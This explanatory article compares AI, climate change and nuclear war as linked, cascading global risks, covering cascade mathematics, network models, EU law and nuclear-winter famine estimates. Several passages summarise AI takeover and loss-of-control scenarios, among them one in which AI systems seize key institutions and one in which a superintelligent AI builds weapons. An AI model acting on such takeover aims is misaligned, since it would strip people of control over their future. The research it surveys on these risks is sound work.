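# AI, climate change and nuclear war compared as linked and cascading risks

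## What does it mean to treat AI, climate change and nuclear war as systemic risks?

Artificial intelligence, climate change and nuclear war are three threats that, on some accounts, could kill a large part of humanity or wreck the systems that feed and govern it. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, with different experts, data and institutions for each. Over the past decade or so, a smaller group has studied them together as systemic risks. On that view, much of the danger comes from the links between them. For example, a drought might weaken a government, which then enters a war it would otherwise have avoided. How AI compares with the other two depends a good deal on whether one studies them separately or together.

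Public comparisons of the three have often been declarations. In June 1988, more than 300 scientists, ministers and officials from 46 countries met in Toronto to discuss how pollution was affecting the atmosphere. The Toronto Conference's *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988) records their conclusion that humanity was running an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war". *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a call for research into worst-case warming, quotes the line as a ranking of climate change. But the participants' sentence also covered the thinning ozone layer and acid rain, and they attached no probability or death toll to any of these.

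The second declaration, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention climate change, but the omission does not imply a judgment about it, since "such as" only introduces examples, and the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate writer Bill McKibben both signed. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

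Both declarations list threats as separate items. But the Toronto participants also claimed that atmospheric change would worsen international tensions and raise the risk of conflict. If so, "second only to nuclear war" is not a clean ranking, because warming causes some of the danger of war. The idea of linked threats is about as old as the ranking. In September of the same year, the Pugwash Council (1988), which leads a scientists' movement against nuclear war, urged scientists to look beyond nuclear weapons to "a broader set of interrelated dangers", including destruction of the environment.

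### One threat at a time

In the older method, researchers assess each threat separately. They multiply the estimated chance that it strikes within some period by the estimated number of people it would kill, then rank the threats by the results. A threat with a 1% chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 10 million. Some authors estimate only the chance of the very worst outcome, as the philosopher Toby Ord did in *The Precipice* (2020), where he ranked AI as the most likely cause.

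This approach has real strengths. It forces people to commit to a number, and it suits a threat like an asteroid, whose arrival doesn't depend on the state of the world's governments. The difficulty is in estimating how many deaths an event would lead to. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) recounts a dispute over volcanoes that illustrates this. Ord put the chance that an eruption this century destroys humanity's long-term prospects at 1 in 10,000. In 2022 Cassidy and Mani replied that the risk could be as high as 1 in 6, and argued that figures like Ord's lead funders to neglect volcanoes. But their figure was the chance that an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation happens at all. Whether such an eruption would destroy humanity's prospects depends largely on factors such as how long the ash dims the sun, how much grain is in store and whether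 ports stay open.

A list with one number per threat also leaves out how the threats affect one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war has a 10% chance of breaking out in some period, and that famine has a 10% chance if there is no war. If war makes no difference to famine, the chance of both is 1%. If war raises the chance of famine to 50%, the chance of both is 5%, and the overall chance of famine rises from 10% to 14%. The list can include those four extra percentage points in its entry for famine, but readers couldn't tell from it that preventing war is one way to prevent famine.

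### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

The systemic method examines in detail the step that the older method treats briefly. Kemp and colleagues divide any risk into four parts, and a single drought can illustrate all four.

The drought is the *hazard*, the event or process that can cause harm. *Exposure* is what the hazard can reach. A drought over a wheat belt reaches every household that buys bread made from that wheat, while one over empty desert harms nobody. *Vulnerability* is how easily the people or systems it reaches are harmed. A country with full granaries and money for imports gets through a failed harvest that causes famine in a poorer neighbour at war. *Response* is what people do about the hazard, and it can make matters worse. A government that bans grain exports protects its own citizens but raises prices for people in other countries.

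Response is the newest of the four. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, explicitly added it in its latest full round of reports. He also describes a case that comes close to a natural experiment, in which the Mayan city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. One left few signs of breakdown, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference, as far as anyone can tell, was that war and inequality had already weakened the city before the crisis. One city proves little, but the case shows why measuring the drought alone would have been a poor way to forecast what happened.

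For climate change, the scheme adds measures of exposure and vulnerability to the temperature forecast. To measure exposure, Kemp and colleagues estimate how many people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. Under a medium-high scenario for emissions and population, they expect around 2 billion by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. To assess vulnerability, they lay the same heat map over an index of fragile states and find a striking overlap. They acknowledge that this is a rough guide to 2070, because the index describes governments as they are now.

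AI fits the scheme less neatly. An AI system is part of the hazard when it helps an attacker break into a power company, but one that the company cannot run without is also a vulnerability, even if nobody ever misuses it. Much of the later disagreement about where AI belongs comes from this double role.

### Cascades, common causes and amplifiers

These researchers use *systemic risk* to mean the risk that arises from links between the parts of a system, which let a local failure spread to the whole. This spread is called a *cascade*, in which one failure causes another, which causes a third. Power grids are the standard example. When an overloaded line shuts down, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and shut down too. In August 2003, a handful of line failures in Ohio left some 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. *Systemic,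 cascading, and compound risks*, from ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans how to feed people after disasters, gives a larger example, in which a severe solar storm knocks out electricity over a wide area and the outage disables whatever depends on power.

Failures with a *common cause* can look like a cascade, but none of them sets off the others. An earthquake, for example, can bring down a power station, a bridge and a hospital within the same minute. *Resilience* (2026) counts both patterns as systemic risk but separates them by where the trouble comes from. The earthquake strikes from outside the system, and the collapsing buildings don't affect the chance of another earthquake, so a coarse model of the whole system is enough. A cascade grows inside the system, so a modeller has to represent the individual parts and their connections to understand it.

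In AI, failures with a common cause and cascades need different remedies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that if hundreds of companies build on one biased language model, hiring, lending and content moderation all go wrong together. Those failures have a common cause, whereas a cascade occurs when, for example, trading programs sell because other trading programs have sold. Cutting the connections between firms would stop the sell-off but wouldn't fix the bias, because every firm would already be using the biased model.

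An *amplifier* makes other hazards more likely or more harmful, whether or not it is a hazard itself. Distrust between two nuclear-armed governments kills nobody directly, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. ALLFED, which uses the terms "risk factor" and "threat multiplier", gives two examples, climate change and AI. Climate change brings drought and heat that kill people and also drive refugees towards countries with more food. Rapid progress in AI may heighten nuclear tensions and make large cyberattacks easier to mount.

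Researchers use the term *polycrisis* for crises that interact and do more harm together than each would alone. In one small-scale example, the COVID-19 pandemic arrived while parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia were suffering one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns kept workers at home while locusts ate the crops, and according to ALLFED, the two together strained food supplies far more than either would have alone. Because the lockdowns were a response to the pandemic rather than the locusts, a separate study of either hazard would probably miss the connection.

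### How large is a global catastrophe?

*Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large loss of life or the breakdown of vital systems worldwide. Three definitions of "very large" set death thresholds that differ by up to a factor of 200. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, and Sundaram and Mani call this the most widely used definition. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit, chose 10% of the world's population, now roughly 800 million people. Kemp and colleagues chose 25%, or about 2 billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They call a 10% loss "decimation", and note that losses on that scale have happened before.

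Whether a past disaster counts as a global catastrophe therefore depends on which threshold is used. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million by the highest estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite. On those higher estimates, it was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's definition but fell far short of the other thresholds. The influenza of 1918 may have killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of those then alive, which is still below the 10% threshold. Most of these authors concede that their numbers are partly arbitrary. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), which offers a framework for how hazards and vulnerabilities combine, treats 10% only as an anchor. Baum and Handoh use no number and define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system. Their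 definition is closer to what people care about, but it cannot be applied in advance without knowing how resilient the system is.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most authors treat it as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk, though *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the two terms can also be synonyms. Kemp objects that defining humanity's prospects or "potential" requires first settling what is valuable, and he calls Ord's version of the definition unworkable. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term for a similar reason and write about extinction and collapse instead.

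The objection has merit, but giving up the term would affect the three threats unequally. In some AI scenarios, most people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers this outcome, while a threshold of 25% dead excludes it. The two declarations have the same problem, because the 1988 participants used nuclear war as their benchmark and the 2023 signatories used extinction, and a nuclear war could be the worst event in history without killing everyone.

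### A different meaning in EU law

In European Union law, "systemic risk" has a different meaning. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (European Commission, *Article 3*). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and their capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread into products that others build on the model. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models,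 restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Legislators and researchers worry about some of the same harms, such as the major accidents and disruption of critical sectors listed in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. But legislators look for the source of the risk in the capabilities of a single model, while researchers look for it in the connections between many things, most of which need not be capable. Hacker and colleagues argue that the legal definition therefore contradicts decades of work on systemic risk. It can miss a modest system embedded in critical infrastructure and catch a huge model with few connections to anything else. They accept that regulators need a clear cutoff and may want to spare small firms, but they object that the Act presents a choice about whom to regulate as a definition of the risk.

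The official code of practice for model providers, from July 2025, narrows the focus further to four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Environmental damage is not on the list, so a company could follow it without ever considering how its model affects the climate. Writers on AI safety use the term differently again, in a sense closer to the researchers'. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), systemic risks come from the way many AI systems interact with markets, democratic institutions and one another, even when each system works as its designers intended.

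### Where the approach came from

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of one local bank frightened depositors at the next, and economists later defined systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just its parts. Hacker and colleagues trace the term's entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, on the links between banks, and its prominence in EU financial law to the crash of 2008. Engineers who studied blackouts worked on the same problem in power grids. Disaster researchers added a focus on victims. *Health impacts of extreme weather events* reports that during the UN's International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction, in the 1990s, these researchers came to explain disasters by exposure and vulnerability as well as by the force of the storm.

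Research on global catastrophes was late to study networks and cascades. Sundaram and Mani, drawing on a history by Beard and Torres, describe two earlier waves, the first of worried scientists, many of them nuclear physicists, and the second of philosophers, led by Bostrom from 2002. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) was an early attempt to quantify how one global risk sets off another, using a model based on the World Economic Forum's survey of experts. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, proposed sorting catastrophes by the critical system they damage, the way the damage spreads and the safeguard that fails. Sorted this way, an asteroid strike and a nuclear war have a good deal in common, because both can fill the sky with dust or soot and ruin harvests.

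Three groups of institutions now do much of this work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge tries to connect research on catastrophe, which has seldom dealt with systemic risk, to research on systemic risk, which has seldom dealt with the worst cases. The Cascade Institute in Canada runs a programme on polycrisis. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), part of that programme, examines the long-term pressures behind polycrisis. The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, works with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction to define hazards, and the two commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review.

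The field is small and concentrated. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk" in a large academic database up to 2024. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for nearly two thirds of the recent literature. Kemp, Arnscheidt, Avin, Sundaram and Mani have all worked at CSER, so their agreement that threats should be studied together is weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected groups would be.

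## How do researchers model a cascade?

Models of cascades range from diagrams that name the parts of a system to equations that predict how far a failure will spread. The diagrams can cover the whole world but contain no numbers. Researchers have mostly applied the equations to power grids and financial markets, which fail often enough to leave good records. Very few people have tried to calculate how AI, climate change and nuclear war might cascade together, and the results so far are weak.

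### The global system

Arnscheidt and colleagues begin their framework with the *global system*, the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations. It includes people, the goods that move between them and the materials they extract from the Earth. They admit that its border with the natural world is fuzzy, since people have changed the climate and the climate affects people. They draw the border anyway because nearly every catastrophe would do its damage through this system. One of the few exceptions is vacuum collapse, a speculative event in physics that would destroy the Earth however well people had prepared.

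Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the system adds to catastrophic risk in four ways. First, it produces most of the hazards. People built nuclear weapons, burn fossil fuels and are developing advanced AI, whereas asteroids come from outside the system. Few organisations are responsible for these hazards. Nine states have nuclear weapons, a handful of companies lead in AI, and 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Arnscheidt and colleagues hold these organisations responsible, but add that incentives reward each one for creating the risk and that governments have failed to change those incentives.

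The system can also make a hazard's effects much larger than its direct impact, which some researchers call *amplification*. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The researchers compare the world to a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a push that takes it over the ridge sends it down into the next valley. The downhill roll stands for feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. For example, governments ban grain exports when prices are already high, and the bans can raise prices further.

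The size of shock the world can withstand depends on its vulnerability, which the authors think is rising. They point to growing connections, shrinking variety and growing dependence on technology that no single person fully understands. They borrow a thought experiment to show how connections can both reduce and increase risk. If 100 ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one does, they all do. Food trade similarly lets a country with a bad harvest buy from its neighbours, but the world now relies on a few staple grains from a few dominant producers, and the failure of one would affect importers everywhere.

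Some risks are *latent*, meaning they stay dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the spraying might work for decades, but temperatures would climb very quickly if a war or an economic collapse stopped it. In another example, the survivors of a global collapse might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations would have burned most of the easily reached coal and oil.

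The framework works well as a checklist. Someone who had assessed AI only as a hazard could use it to ask what depends on AI and what would happen if it stopped. But the framework is not enough to determine whether linking systems together is a good idea on balance, because that depends on how often one fails and how strongly its failure affects the others. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that they have not built a complete causal model. They also concede that the model of a hazard striking a system fits poorly when hazards move slowly or set each other off, and they suggest that the Cascade Institute's distinction between slow stresses and sudden triggers could help.

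### When each failure causes others

The simplest way to put numbers on a cascade is a *branching process*. Each failure causes some number of further failures, R on average, and each of those causes R more. Epidemiologists use the same letter for the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. Starting from one failure, the expected number in the next generation is R, then R × R in the one after that, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is easy to calculate:

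1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 0.5, the total is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is the original failure plus one more. If R is 0.9, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the total grows fivefold while R less than doubles. At 0.95 the total is 20, and at 0.99 it is 100. The same reduction in R therefore prevents far more failures in a fragile system than in a robust one. Lowering R by 0.1 prevents five failures if R starts at 0.9, but only a third of a failure if it starts at 0.5. R is also the share of all failures that other failures triggered, which is nine in ten when R is 0.9. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) shows this for events in markets.

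At R = 1, each generation is on average as large as the one before, so the expected total is infinite. Even so, a cascade that starts from a single event dies out with probability 1, according to *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). Most of these cascades are tiny, but a few are so large that they make the average infinite.

If each failure causes more than one further failure on average (R above 1), a cascade in the model may never stop. The chance of this depends on how the number of further failures varies around that average. Modellers often assume a Poisson distribution, which suits a system where many parts each have a small chance of failing. Under that assumption, when R is 1.1, a single failure has about an 18% chance of starting a runaway cascade. In a real system, even a runaway cascade ends when too few parts are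 left to fail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes how cascades then tend to fall into two groups, small ones that soon stop and huge ones.

Cascades can vary widely in size around the average. With an R of 0.9 and the same Poisson assumption, 41% of initial failures cause no further failures, but the standard deviation of the total number of failures is 30, three times the average. The operators of such a system could see a long run of minor incidents and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

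Threats as different as war and famine need more than a single R. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) extends the method to several kinds of failure at once. In a blackout, these might be failed lines, customers without power and substations cut off from the grid. The paper replaces R with a table showing how many failures of each kind, on average, a failure of any given kind causes. Whether cascades die out depends on the table's largest eigenvalue, which describes how fast failures of all kinds grow together from one generation to the next.

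An invented example shows why this matters for linked threats. Suppose that each failure in the power or food supply causes an average of 0.6 further failures in the same system. Studied separately, each system looks fairly safe, with an expected total of 2.5 failures. If each failure also causes an average of 0.3 failures in the other system, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. If that 0.3 rises to 0.4, the largest eigenvalue reaches 1.

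This is about the clearest mathematical argument for studying threats together. Qi and colleagues found the effect in simulated blackouts, which were closer to the threshold when they counted the links between kinds of failure. But weak links matter little. In the same calculation, cross-links of 0.05 raise the total only from 2.5 to about 2.9. Anyone arguing that AI, war and climate change belong in one model therefore has to show that the links between them are strong, not just that they exist.

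### Two networks that depend on each other

A branching process leaves out the layout of a system, so it cannot represent a power station that still runs but is cut off from everyone who needs it. Network models can represent this, but *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reports that researchers mostly studied one network at a time until 2010. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out what happens when two networks depend on each other.

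One example is a model of a power network and a communication network. The computers need electricity from the power stations, which need the computers to control them. In the model, each station is paired with one computer, and each depends on the other. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

Suppose some power stations fail at random. Their computers fail too, which breaks up the communication network, and any computers outside its main cluster stop working. The stations that relied on those computers then fail, which cuts off more stations. The damage travels back and forth between the power and communication networks until it stops spreading or nothing is left.

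In one example, two large networks have random links, and each station or computer has an average of four links within its own network. A single network of this kind shrinks gradually as its members fail, and it loses its main cluster only when 75% of them have failed. If the two networks depend on each other, both collapse when about 39% of the members of one fail. At that point, the working share of each network drops from about 31% to zero. By the same equations, a single network that had lost 39% of its members would still have about 54% of the original number working. An engineer who tested the two networks separately would therefore underestimate the risk of total collapse.

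Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs, which helps a single network survive random failures, makes networks that depend on each other more vulnerable. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected member of the other, so the hubs fail more easily. An approaching collapse can also be hard to recognise. In *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (2012), cascades near the threshold pass through a long plateau, in which failures continue slowly before the whole system collapses.

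The abruptness depends on how tightly the networks are linked. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) explains that the decline is gradual again if only a small share of the members of each network depend on the other. Some engineers doubt that the model describes real grids. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) replaced the simple rules for spreading failure with models based on the physics of electricity. More links between power and communications made the grid less vulnerable, except in the most extreme case, where any communication failure immediately caused a power failure. Buldyrev and colleagues had assumed something close to that case.

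Both results can be right, because they describe different kinds of dependence. A link that carries useful information helps operators contain a failure, while a link that a system cannot run without spreads it. The distinction probably applies to AI too. A grid operator that uses AI to spot faults sooner has added a helpful link, but one whose grid stops when the AI service goes down has created the kind of dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues warned about. Counting the connections between AI and other systems would not distinguish these two cases.

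### A model that includes AI

Few quantitative studies cover AI together with other global threats. One is *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, conducted at Stanford University. In it, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) asked how many catastrophes would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction, and projected the answer to 2075.

The researchers started with 19 indicators, including world economic output, trade, population, military spending, carbon dioxide in the air and the number of transistors on a chip. They extended the past trend of each one to 2075, then adjusted the curves to fit five scenarios: a technological boom that ends in collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, leaks of synthetic organisms or compounds from laboratories, and a third world war. In the climate scenario, for example, warming exceeds 2°C from 2040, and a global drought destroys half of food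 production in 2055. A "high" impact changes an indicator's growth rate by 50%, a "medium" one by 30% and a "low" one by up to 10%.

How the researchers combined the stories matters more than the stories themselves. In most cases, they modeled a single catastrophe as slower growth. For several at once, they made growth negative and allowed very little rebound before 2075. In the "monster" scenario, where all five stories come true, they multiplied the damage by a further 1.1 to 1.3.

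Under these rules, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years. The world war comes closest to an exception, because economic output falls to 80% below its 2025 level in 2070 and barely returns to the 2025 level by 2075. When several catastrophes strike close together around 2050, the world does not recover within 25 years. If they also make each other modestly worse, three to five are enough to start a decline towards extinction through economic effects alone.

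*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* is not consistent about that headline number, though. Elsewhere it reports that if two catastrophes together do only twice the damage of one, severe effects begin only with five to seven catastrophes. Its conclusion answers the original question with "two or more". The number evidently depends on how strongly catastrophes interact, which the authors assumed and did not measure.

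Much of the contrast between one catastrophe and several also follows from the model's rules. In Undheim and Ahmad's data, world output grew by 3.5% a year. A "high" impact halves this rate to 1.75%, but the economy still grows by 54% over 25 years, compared with 136% without the shock. Such an economy hardly needs to recover, whereas one that shrinks with almost no rebound has no way to do so. Undheim and Ahmad had reasons for their choices (they based the length of a crisis on the Great Depression of the 1930s, for example), but they acknowledge that they did not trace how one event would lead to another. Their model calculates what would happen if catastrophes multiplied each other's damage, but it is not evidence that they would.

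A different problem is that a catastrophe can appear in a model's results as an economic boom. In the runaway AI story, AI systems and their wealthy allies take over key institutions, and by 2070 a class of human–machine hybrids governs the world. Economic output soars in the model, but this outcome would be a catastrophe for anyone whose main fear about AI is that people will lose control of their future.

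The paper describes its economic model as simplified, says that it measured only effects on growth, and calls for future work that includes deaths. It says a fuller model would probably give worse results, and proposes using up to 1,000 times as many indicators. More indicators would probably help less than good measurements of a few links, such as how much a failed harvest raises the chance of war.

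### Tracing the steps from hazard to harm

Another approach traces the order of events without using numbers. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) argues that warnings about extinction from AI seldom explain how the world would get from today's systems to a catastrophe. He proposes *risk pathway modelling*, which identifies a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence for each risk, then shows the steps between them in a flowchart.

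For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI tool that helps to design organisms. Someone with bad intentions uses it to design, produce and release a dangerous agent, and many people die. Drawing these steps shows where people could intervene. Developers might limit what the tool can do, and health authorities might prepare to contain an outbreak. Chin does the same for cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He pairs each one with a precedent. For gradual loss of control, which resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating AI harm, he chooses the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to cut the value of US shares by almost $1 trillion within half an hour. The shift to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years.

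Some of the pathways are much more detailed than others. The one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI builds biological weapons and drones. The environmental pathway runs from data centres' heavy energy use through carbon-intensive electricity to environmental harm, with no single event in between. In the geopolitical pathway, a race to develop AI raises tensions between countries until a war breaks out. Chin writes that almost anything could trigger that war. He may well be right, since small incidents have started large wars, but this leaves the pathway vague at the step that matters most for comparing AI with nuclear war.

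Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, which is understandable because uncertainty about each step compounds along a pathway. In an invented example with five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 3%. If the true figure for each step could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the result ranges from 0.2% to 17%.

A pathway also follows a single line of events, so it cannot show how a cascade branches. Chin analyses his six risks separately, though he notes that real ones would mix. In his example, an AI race helps produce an authoritarian government that launches an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. A flowchart can show this sequence, but not whether it is more likely than thousands of others.

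### What can researchers check the models against?

Power grids offer the best test because lines fail often and utilities record the times. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) analysed 14 years of records from a large North American utility, covering 10,942 automatic line outages. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came an hour or more after the previous one. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked a new generation of outages.

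This gave 6,687 cascades, of which 84% ended with the first generation. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average, so by the formula above an initial outage produces a total of about 1.4. Spreading still made large events much more common. Only 0.2% of the cascades began with more than five outages, but 2.7% had more than five by the time they ended.

The same records show how easily a common cause can be mistaken for a cascade. In cascades that involved bad weather, R was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the rest. Part of the difference may be real, if failures spread more easily through a grid under strain. But a storm can also knock down one line after another directly, and a method based on timing counts each new outage as caused by an earlier one. Dobson and colleagues warn that their data cannot fully separate the two explanations. They might have missed the problem without the dispatchers'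 notes on what caused each outage. Telling a common cause from a cascade will be much harder for a famine and a war that each happen once, in the same decade, than for thousands of recorded outages.

Financial markets supply even more data, and researchers still disagree about R. Their models treat each trade or price change as an event that makes others more likely for a while. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) reports that a model with R at exactly 1 fits market data well, which would mean that markets are always on the edge of a runaway cascade. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of high-speed trading, cautions that an estimate of exactly 1 more likely means that background conditions changed during the period, or that the model or the calculation is wrong. The difference matters because the expected total is 10 events at an R of 0.9 and has no limit at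 1.

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* comes closest to testing a model of how global risks cascade. It fits a survey-based model to a record of past events and separates risks that arose by themselves from risks that others set off. The model matched the record significantly better with links between the risks than without them. This is modest evidence that global risks spread to one another. But the record contains no event that killed a tenth of humanity, so it cannot show whether the links would behave the same way during such an event.

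Researchers cannot directly test whether AI would cause human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should run the experiment unless they are already confident that the hypothesis is false. The paper turns to theoretical models instead and sets out five conditions that a model must meet to be informative about the argument for extinction. It takes no position on whether that argument is correct. Researchers also cannot stage a nuclear war to see what happens to the food supply, but they can test parts of that chain, such as how soot blocks sunlight or how crops respond to cold. They cannot yet test the corresponding parts of an AI takeover, because those depend on systems that do not exist.

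Even a good estimate of R from ordinary times may be wrong in a crisis. On Dobson's grid, each initial outage led to a total of about 1.15 outages in fair weather and about 2.2 in bad weather. Engineers with only fair-weather records would therefore have underestimated the bad-weather total, whether the storms or the grid caused the extra outages. Economic and political records since 1945 have a similar gap, because they include no nuclear exchange and no simultaneous failure of several major harvests on the scale that catastrophe modellers consider. An R estimated from them could be much too low for a world with several such crises at once. It could also be too high, if governments cooperate more in a grave emergency than in a mild one.

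## How do nuclear war and climate change cascade?

In the largest nuclear wars that researchers have modelled, most deaths are from hunger and occur far from any explosion. Climate change could also do much of its worst damage by disrupting food supplies, though more slowly and through more steps that depend on how people react. Researchers have decades of measurements for some steps in these two chains, but only disputed statistics or a few historical cases for others.

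### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear weapon that explodes over a city starts fires that produce soot. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, can block sunlight for years. The land then cools and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists first warned about this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

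Xia, Robock and colleagues published the main estimate of famine after a nuclear war in 2022. In their six scenarios, a week-long war in May puts between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is between Russia and the United States with its allies. The researchers used a climate model to calculate changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, then fed these into models of crops and fisheries. From the results, they estimated how many people each country could feed by the end of the following year, after it had used up its food stores.

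| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

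The smallest war cuts calories from major crops by 7% for five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The largest cools farmland by up to 14.8 °C and cuts those calories by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The modelled population is 6.7 billion, so the smallest war kills about 4% of people, below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Only the wars with at least 37 million tonnes of soot pass the 25% threshold that Kemp and colleagues use. Even the largest war leaves survivors, especially in Australia and New Zealand. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

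These death tolls depend heavily on what governments do. Xia and colleagues assumed that exporting countries would keep all their food and international trade would stop. If people instead shared food evenly across the world, everyone could eat normally after the smallest war. Everyone could survive even the war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot if they also wasted no food at home and ate all the crops now fed to animals.

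The no-war baseline shows how much the trade assumption matters. If food trade ended without a war, 5.2% of people, or about 350 million, would not have enough to eat. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, because in the war scenario people eat half the grain that would otherwise go to livestock. The famine predicted after a small nuclear war therefore depends mostly on the assumption that trade stops, while after the largest war there would be too little food even if countries shared all of it.

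Xia and colleagues left out some things that would reduce the famine, such as cold-tolerant crops and foods that need little sunlight. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make it worse. Other harms seem small compared with hunger. Soot damages the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet light, but *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the smallest war would cause no more than 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century.

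The models also leave out effects beyond food. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that even a "limited" exchange could disrupt power, water and finance far from the blasts and overwhelm governments when people need them most. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong those links would be.

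### How much soot would rise?

Scientists disagree most fiercely about the first step. Modellers of nuclear winter had usually assumed how much soot would reach a given height. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons, simulated the fires instead. They used the same war of 100 small weapons between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain would remove it fairly quickly. None of the simulations led to a nuclear winter.

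The Los Alamos team also simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at an altitude of 9 to 13 km, and got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. The two sides therefore mostly agree on how high-altitude soot would affect the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that they differ over where the soot comes from and what kind of fire would follow the explosion.

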